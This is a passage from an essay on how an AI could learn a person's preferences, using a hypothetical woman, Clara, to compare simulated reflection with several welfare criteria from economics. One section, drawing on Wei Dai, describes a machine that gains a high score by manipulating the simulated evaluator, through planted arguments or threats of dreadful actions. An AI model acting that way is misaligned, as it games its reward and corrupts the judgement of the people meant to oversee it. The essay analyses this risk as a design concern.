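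Centuries of thought could also turn her into someone else. Suppose each simulated year brings a 1% chance of a lasting change that the present Clara would find appalling. The chance of at least one such change in 300 years is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The designer could have each copy work for a single day and leave notes for a fresh copy the next morning. No copy would grow old or lonely. But the notes would matter more and more, and a fresh Clara who trusted them could endorse conclusions she would have rejected on the first day. Because Armstrong's questions are short, they keep her much closer to who she is now, but they also leave most of her ignorance and many of her mistakes uncorrected.

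### An optimiser that can influence the verdict

The cryptographer Wei Dai pointed out a different danger, which comes from the machine that is supposed to act on the verdict. On one reading of Christiano's construction, the deliberation ends in a single number, and the machine tries to make that number as high as possible. This works only if the number depends on what the machine does in the real world. The reflecting Clara therefore has to learn about the real world, perhaps by simulating it on her enormous computer, and her simulation will include the machine.

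The machine can foresee this. It could write a very persuasive argument for a high number where Clara would come across it, or arrange to do something dreadful unless the number is high. Her output depends on what she calculates the machine will do, so the machine can affect it by choosing what to do, even though she exists only as a piece of mathematics and no signal passes from the machine to her. Dai calls this acausal control, and he worries that the machine would use it to make her define a utility that is easy to maximise. It would only have to persuade a hypothetical person to get a better score, whereas in the example with Bob it had to change a real person's mind.

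Clara could avoid the machine's influence by refusing to look at anything it does until she has worked out how to look safely, and she has centuries to do so. This helps only if she recognises the danger before she first looks. She might also encounter the danger without looking at the real world, because the possible worlds she studies may contain imagined machines that argue just as well.

A stricter design would have her finish a rule for scoring every possible world before she learned anything about the actual machine. The machine would apply the rule without consulting her again, and nothing it did could change the rule. But she would have to write the rule without seeing the futures the machine will find when it searches for high scores. If the rule greatly overrated one of them, she would no longer be there to correct it.

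## Evaluating outcomes without a single utility function

Correction and reflection were both meant to turn Clara's conflicting answers into one scale. A designer could also leave the conflict unresolved and act only on what the answers support. Ways of doing this are easiest to compare on a single set of answers.

Suppose he asks Clara to choose between the research post (A), the teaching post (B) and her present job (C). He uses two wordings, one that emphasizes what she would gain from each option and one that emphasizes what she would give up for it. He offers her every combination of the options, three times with the gains wording and twice with the losses wording. She answers the same way each time she hears the same wording.

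| Options offered | Her choice, gains wording (3 rounds) | Her choice, losses wording (2 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B |
| A or C | A | A |
| B or C | B | B |
| A, B or C | A | B |

Only the order of the research and teaching posts changes with the wording.

### A set of utility functions

With the gains wording, Clara's choices fit the utilities she had before: 1 for the research post, 0.7 for the teaching post and 0 for her present job. Suppose that questions about lotteries in the losses wording give 0.8, 1 and 0 instead. The designer could keep both functions and count one option as at least as good as another only if both agree. For lotteries X and Y and a set U of utility functions, the rule is

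X ≿ Y exactly when Σ p_X(o) × u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) × u(o) for every u in U.

*Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) shows that if a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness, a set of utility functions represents them. The person considers one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. The set is unique in a well-defined sense. So a person with gaps in her preferences can still have something very like a utility function.

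In Clara's case, both functions rank A and B above C, but they order A and B differently. The set of functions can also account for the extra $500, which no single score could. Suppose the teaching post with the extra $500 scores 0.71 on one function and 1.01 on the other. It scores higher than the original teaching post on both functions, but higher than the research post on only one.

The set can settle some decisions even though it doesn't rank the two posts. Suppose again that a machine can accept the teaching post for Clara or turn it down and pursue the research post, with her present job as the fallback. At a 60% chance of success, accepting scores higher than pursuing on both the gains function (0.7 against 0.6) and the losses function (1 against 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48). At an 80% chance, pursuing scores higher on the gains function (0.8 against 0.7), but accepting scores higher on the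 losses function (1 against 0.64). Under the set, the machine should therefore accept if the chance is 70% or less. Above 70%, the set doesn't settle the decision.

A machine that chooses arbitrarily when the functions disagree can do harm. If Clara holds the improved teaching post, the machine might swap it for the research post, and later swap that for the original teaching post. Neither swap alone gives her a post that both functions rank lower, but both rank the original teaching post below the improved one. The machine can avoid this by keeping a record of what it gave up and refusing anything that every function ranks below it. Clara escaped the money pump against gaps by a similar policy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that designers can build useful AI systems whose preferences are coherent only locally and fit no utility function. The drawback of keeping a record is that the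 machine's decisions now depend on its history as well as its current options.

A simulated Clara would have to report a set of utility functions instead of one score per future. She could leave out mixtures of functions already in the set, because a mixture ranks two futures the same way whenever all the functions in it do. To check the set, the designer would need to know how incomplete the real Clara's preferences are. Karni and Vierø propose ways to measure this that give a person an incentive to answer honestly. The designer would also have to make sure that the set reflects incompleteness in Clara's preferences and not the model's lack of information about her.

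### Options that Clara never passes up for something worse

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a criterion that needs only choices. They separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions, such as the wording or the time of the choice, which may affect what a person picks but don't count in judging how well off she is. Their criterion, written P*, is

X P* Y exactly when Clara never chooses Y while X is available, whatever the conditions.

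She never takes her present job when either post is on offer, so the criterion ranks both posts above it. She has chosen each post over the other, so the criterion doesn't rank one above the other. The two utility functions gave the same partial ranking. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the criterion always matches unanimity across wordings if a person maximises some utility function under each wording and faces every menu under every wording.

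The criterion can't rank options in a cycle, however erratic Clara's choices are. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C and C above A. If she were offered all three, she couldn't choose any of them, because each has another ranked above it. But she must choose one. This proof requires her choice from all three options together. If the designer asked only about pairs and she chose in a cycle, the criterion would cycle too.

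The criterion also never ranks something she chose below something else she could have had. It ranks the most pairs of any criterion with this property, because if another criterion ranked an additional pair, say X above Y, there would be at least one occasion on which she chose Y when X was available.

The designer still has to decide what belongs to an outcome and what is only a condition of choosing. Under Broome's rule, this depended on what could be a reason for a preference. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that an outcome includes only what would stay the same if somebody else made the decision. If a planner picks a red car for Clara, it is still red but no longer "chosen by Clara". By this test, the cowardice Clara would feel after turning down the post abroad isn't part of the outcome, because if a machine had decided for her, she wouldn't have turned anything down. The test suits a machine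 that decides on her behalf, though other analysts may draw the line differently and still use the criterion.

The criterion pays for its caution with silence, and a single slip can cause it. In the earlier model of noisy choice, Clara picked her present job over the teaching post about 3% of the time, although it was much worse for her. If the designer asks her 50 times, the chance that she does so at least once is

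1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%,

and after that the criterion no longer says that the teaching post is better.

Bernheim and Rangel propose discarding choices in which a person misperceived her options. For example, American visitors to Britain get hurt because they look left before stepping into the road, but this doesn't show that they wanted to be hit by a car. Evidence about what someone noticed or understood can identify such cases. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that when someone's choices are all close to the best ones under some utility function, their criterion gives nearly the same verdicts as that function. This result doesn't cover large mistakes, even rare ones, so someone has to find and remove them. In a simulation, that person would also have to work out whether a mistake was Clara's or the language model's.

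Asking Clara which wording to trust wouldn't settle the matter either. As Bernheim and Rangel point out, her answer would be one more choice, and her choices give no reason to let it override the others.

For this criterion, the simulated Clara would choose from every menu under every wording that counts, then report a partial ranking. Ten futures make 1,013 menus of two or more. A simulation can easily choose from all of them, but the real Clara can't, so nobody could check most of the answers. Park and colleagues' simulations also repeated their earlier answers far more than people do. If a simulated Clara did the same, she might never show the real Clara's occasional reversals, and the criterion would then rank pairs on which the real Clara's choices conflict.

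### Counting swaps

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, look for the complete ranking that comes closest to a person's choices. For each choice, they count how many options on the menu a ranking places above the one she took. These are the options that would have to change places with her choice to make it the best on the menu. The score of a ranking is

Σ f(menu, choice) × (number of options on the menu ranked above the choice),

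where f is the share of all her choices that were of that kind. The ranking with the lowest score wins.

If Clara's ranking is A, B, C, all her answers to the gains wording fit it. In each round with the losses wording, she picks B over the higher-ranked A twice, once from the pair and once from the full menu. That makes two swaps a round, or four in total, and the other rankings need more.

| Ranking, best first | Swaps, gains wording (3 rounds) | Swaps, losses wording (2 rounds) | Total |
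|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| B, C, A | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| C, A, B | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| C, B, A | 15 | 6 | 21 |

The measure therefore ranks the research post above the teaching post, a pair that the two cautious approaches did not rank. With 20 choices in all, the winning score is 4/20 = 0.2. Apesteguia and Ballester use this score to indicate how far to trust the ranking, since a person who always followed one ranking would score 0.

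But the research post wins only because the designer used the gains wording more often. If he had used it twice and the losses wording three times, the totals for the first two rankings would be 6 and 4, and the teaching post would win. If he had used each wording equally often, the posts would tie. Clara would answer each question the same way in every case. Bernheim and Rangel object to counting for this sort of reason. Anyone can add variants of a condition, so there is no natural way to count them. People may also judge best in an unusual condition, for example if they understand their options only when somebody explains them in a particular way.

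Apesteguia and Ballester can reply with a theorem. Suppose Clara has a true ranking but makes mistakes, and that for any two options, she picks the better one more often than the worse one across all the menus that contain both. Then the measure recovers her true ranking, and only that ranking if every menu appears in the data. The proof starts from any wrong ranking, which must have two neighbouring options in the wrong order. Exchanging them changes the number of swaps only where she chose one of the two from a menu that contains both. Because she picks the better one more often, the exchange can't increase the total number of swaps. Repeating this leads to the true ranking.

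The condition holds in many models of error, including the random-utility model with independent noise. This answer works well when mistakes are scattered, but it doesn't settle Clara's case. Each wording pushes her consistently in one direction, so the designer's choice of wordings determines which post she picks more often. The condition can also fail when people overlook options, because they may rarely choose a good option that they rarely notice. Lu and Netzer extended the measure from finite lists to consumer choice among infinitely many options, and found that a suitable version of the condition holds in some models and fails in others.

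The swaps measure can even contradict Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, which never overrules a choice. In an example like one from Apesteguia and Ballester, someone makes 100 choices. She takes A over B 45 times, B over C 45 times, C over A five times, and B five times when all three are available. The ranking A, B, C needs only ten swaps, the fewest of any ranking. But she never chose A when C was available, so Bernheim and Rangel's criterion puts C above A. Under the swaps measure, the 90 choices that don't compare A with C outweigh the five that do. Whether that is sensible depends on whether those five were slips, which we can't determine from the counts alone.

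To use the measure, the designer would need the distribution of the simulated Clara's answers across different wordings, and he would have to choose how much weight to give each wording. He could weight each one by how often she would come across it in life, but this would give the most influence to whoever talks to her most.

### Opportunities instead of outcomes

Robert Sugden, a critic of corrected preferences, evaluates people's opportunities instead of ranking outcomes. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma 2020) describes this proposal from Sugden's book *The Community of Advantage* (2018). Under his opportunity criterion, a person is better off whenever she keeps all the options she had and gains another, regardless of which option she prefers or whether her preferences are consistent. Sugden works in the social contract tradition and thinks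 an economist should address citizens and show each of them that a proposal is in her interests. Clara can welcome an additional option without knowing what she will want when she chooses.

The criterion ranks having all three of Clara's options above having any two, and having two above having only one of those two. It doesn't rank A against B, or having only the research post against having only her present job, although she preferred the post under both wordings. A machine that followed the criterion would try to keep both offers open and leave the decision to Clara. If the machine had to let one offer lapse while she was out of reach, the criterion wouldn't help it choose which.

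More options can also make a choice worse. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who picks strawberry jam over any other single flavour but takes no jam when there are thirty flavours. By Sugden's criterion, having thirty flavours is an improvement. A defender of the criterion could reply that she is still free to take the strawberry, and that anyone who removes the other flavours for her benefit has to decide what she really wants.

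Thoma objects to the argument that leads to the criterion. She accepts Sugden's case against the idea that everyone has a complete and consistent ranking hidden behind their mistakes, but denies that this is a sufficient reason to stop ranking outcomes. On her account, what matters is a person's desires about particular features of the options, such as discovery or closeness to family. Clara's choice between the two posts changes with the wording, so her desires may be too imprecise to settle it. They are apparently precise enough to rule out her present job, which she rejects under both wordings. On this reading, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion can be used to identify what her desires determine without assuming that she has a hidden ranking.

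This seems right about the example, where Sugden's criterion ignores a comparison on which all of Clara's answers agree. But Thoma raises a difficulty for her own side. Bernheim and Rangel discard some choices as mistakes, which allows others to correct a person's judgement about how to get what she wants. If we defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them, it isn't obvious why we shouldn't also defer to them when they are wrong about the means. Sugden can say that his criterion never corrects anyone. That is attractive in a rule for governments, but a machine acting for Clara needs some latitude about means. If she asks it to book a flight to her interview and gives the wrong date, it should at least tell her.

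On Sugden's view, the machine does not need a ranking from a simulated Clara. It would need to know which options are really open to her, for example whether she qualifies for a visa, and she is not an especially good source for that.

### Norms for the machine's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose holding AI systems to normative standards that suit their social roles. A system with a narrow task should meet the criteria for that task, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. The people a system affects should negotiate and agree on these standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think that learning a reward function from preferences can be suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on one scale.

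A role of this kind bears on what a machine should do about Clara's reversal, though it doesn't rank her three options. A good careers adviser who noticed the reversal would tell her that her answer depends on the description, and let her compare both descriptions. He wouldn't choose the one that produced the answer he wanted. A machine that only maximises her reported satisfaction has no such reason to avoid choosing a description for the answer it produces.

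Norms may have the same defects as preferences. People disagree about how far an adviser should push a client, and their answers probably depend on how the question is worded. If designers learn the norms by asking people, they may be replacing one set of unstable answers with another.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish a judgement about a particular norm from an all-things-considered preference, and this distinction supports a partial reply. People who would rank the careers differently can agree on whether the adviser concealed the length of the contract, because that question is much narrower than which life is better for Clara. They can also argue about a norm in public, revise it, and adopt different norms for different systems without first agreeing on a ranking of outcomes. The reply works best for norms that most people already accept, such as honesty. It is weaker for contested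 duties, such as whether an assistant should encourage someone to want more when they have learned to expect little.

Some roles also require preferences. If Clara were unconscious and an assistant had to decide as she would have, it would need at least a partial ranking of the treatments. In most other roles, a simulated Clara wouldn't have to rank futures. For example, she could play the client in a test and report whether the adviser answered her question, left something out or pressed her too hard. Developers could compare these reports with those of real clients, because simulated and real clients can both have the conversation being judged.
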